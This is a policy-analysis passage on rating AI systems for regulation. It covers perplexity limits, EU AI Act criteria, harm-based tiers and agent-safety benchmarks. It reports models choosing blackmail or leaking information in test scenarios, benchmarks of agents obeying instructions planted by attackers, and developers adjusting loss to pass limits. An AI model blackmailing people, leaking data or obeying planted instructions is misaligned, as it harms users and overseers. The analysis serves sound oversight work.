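Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, which is in the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

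*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the more basic problem that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
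| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but their index scores were 15.5 points apart, about as much as Anthropic's index used to rise in a year. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, although their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

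Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. But a perplexity limit would do little to restrain autonomy, in the sense of the capacity for unaided work, because reinforcement learning is also a main way to teach a model to work through long tasks. Kaplan warns that such a limit could even push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Developers could also change a model's loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test.

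### Tiers based on harm

Other schemes use several criteria without counting properties. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Annex XIII lists other criteria for the European Commission to consider, including a model's size, its adaptability to new tasks, its level of autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. Generality and autonomy are both on this list, but they contribute to a single yes-or-no decision. Correlation between them therefore distorts the result less than it would in a count, where it could move a model up several tiers. The Act's compute threshold is also lower than a safe harbor at 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed it but could still qualify for the safe harbor.

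Many AI companies divide risks by type of harm in their safety frameworks. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) names cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as the risks that companies and regulators agree on. Some companies add loss of control, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 includes AI systems that replicate and adapt on their own. Under this approach, a virology system would face strict rules for biological risk even if it were narrow and passive. But the thresholds won't be independent, because a gain in general ability can bring a model closer to several of them at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, became much better at hacking through general training even though Moonshot had removed security material.

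Caputo and colleagues report on a meeting of experts organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They recommend basing tiers on expected harm, which combines the likelihood and severity of each harm. In one of their illustrations, an 85% chance of minor harm is acceptable but a 95% chance is not, and a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance is not. These chances depend partly on the abilities of a model's users and the safeguards around it, so two copies of the same model could belong in different tiers.

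Expected harm can rank systems quite differently from a count. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is a harmful mistake. Unchecked, it makes about ten harmful mistakes a day. If a person checks every action and catches 90% of the mistakes, about one a day remains. A better agent that makes one harmful mistake in 10,000 actions would also cause about one a day, unchecked. A count could put the better agent in a higher tier because it is more competent and more independent, although both cause the same number of accidents. The count makes more sense for deliberate misuse, since a more competent agent can help a criminal do more damage.

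The main difficulty is estimating how likely each harm is. Caputo and colleagues think this is most feasible for cyberattacks, because people already report many incidents and minor attacks will probably come before major ones. They consider the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate, and that is the main risk the three-property schemes are meant to prevent. Where risks can't be quantified, Caputo and colleagues suggest basing tiers on scenarios, or on capabilities if scenarios don't work either. A regulator concerned about loss of control might therefore still end up measuring autonomy, generality and intelligence.

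Caputo and colleagues would also guard against rating errors by adding a safety margin at each boundary, so that a borderline system goes into the stricter tier. The margin would be larger where measurements are less certain. They would also reclassify a system whenever its abilities or surroundings change substantially, for example when someone builds better software around it.

### Why safety scores need separate attention

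A general factor for ability doesn't imply a general factor for safe behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked whether one agent-safety test could stand in for another. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

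Eighteen models completed every test except AgentDojo, which only five completed. The three remaining safety tests ranked the models very differently. When Wang and colleagues analysed the scores from these three tests together with two knowledge tests, the median correlation was only 0.22 and parallel analysis retained no factors.

This is weak evidence that no common factor exists. Eighteen models are too few to detect a modest one, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about underlying factors. The result also depends on how they treated the scores. The largest eigenvalue was about 2.0 when they used ranks, below the threshold of 2.18, but about 2.4 with the original scores, which would have passed. An earlier result shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across all 18 the correlation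 was 0.02.

Some of the safety scores also reward things other than safety. On R-Judge's main measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but was one of the weakest models in the group on science questions.

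The results are more useful as a warning against inferring a model's tendencies from its abilities. More knowledgeable models did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). In a larger group of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, and the data don't show whether it is real. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. A regulator who wants to know about this kind of initiative has to test for it, because neither a capability index nor a count of strong properties would reveal it.

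### Whether correlated axes are worth keeping

The case for a single rating is strongest for general-purpose language models, because their scores on ordinary tests and agent tests mostly rise together. Three ratings would cost more than one, introduce more errors and give companies three definitions to argue over. If autonomy means the ability to work unaided, a regulator who already has a good capability index would learn fairly little from rating autonomy separately.

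But rules have to work for unusual systems too. At a correlation of 0.8, a regulator with 1,000 systems would still have about 307 in the middle tiers under the simple model above. With a single score, it would regulate some of them too strictly and others too loosely. The score would also be a poor guide to the risk of narrow systems, which might excel at one dangerous task and fail everything else in the index.

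Correlations among today's products are also weak evidence of what companies would build under different rules. If passive systems faced much lighter duties, some companies would sell them, and the correlation would fall. How far it could fall depends on whether developers can change the properties separately. The training experiments suggest that developers can leave much of the skill of working alone out of small models, but nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

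The strongest reason to keep autonomy as a separate axis is that permissions can change it without changing capability. Anthropic's switch to automatic approval in Claude Code made the agent more independent, but the change would not have appeared in any capability index. A regulator could likewise reduce the risk from a capable model by requiring approval for certain actions, without waiting for researchers to learn how to remove an ability.

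Such a limit works only as well as it is enforced. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withhold tools, record what the model does and suspend customers who break the rules, but it has no such control over a model that people can download. Aguirre proposes that regulators assume users will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. Caputo and colleagues would put a sufficiently dangerous one in the unacceptable tier regardless of its safeguards. The autonomy rating of a downloadable model should therefore reflect what it could do with good software and no restrictions, while the rating of a model that stays on a company's servers can reflect what the company actually allows, as long as someone checks.
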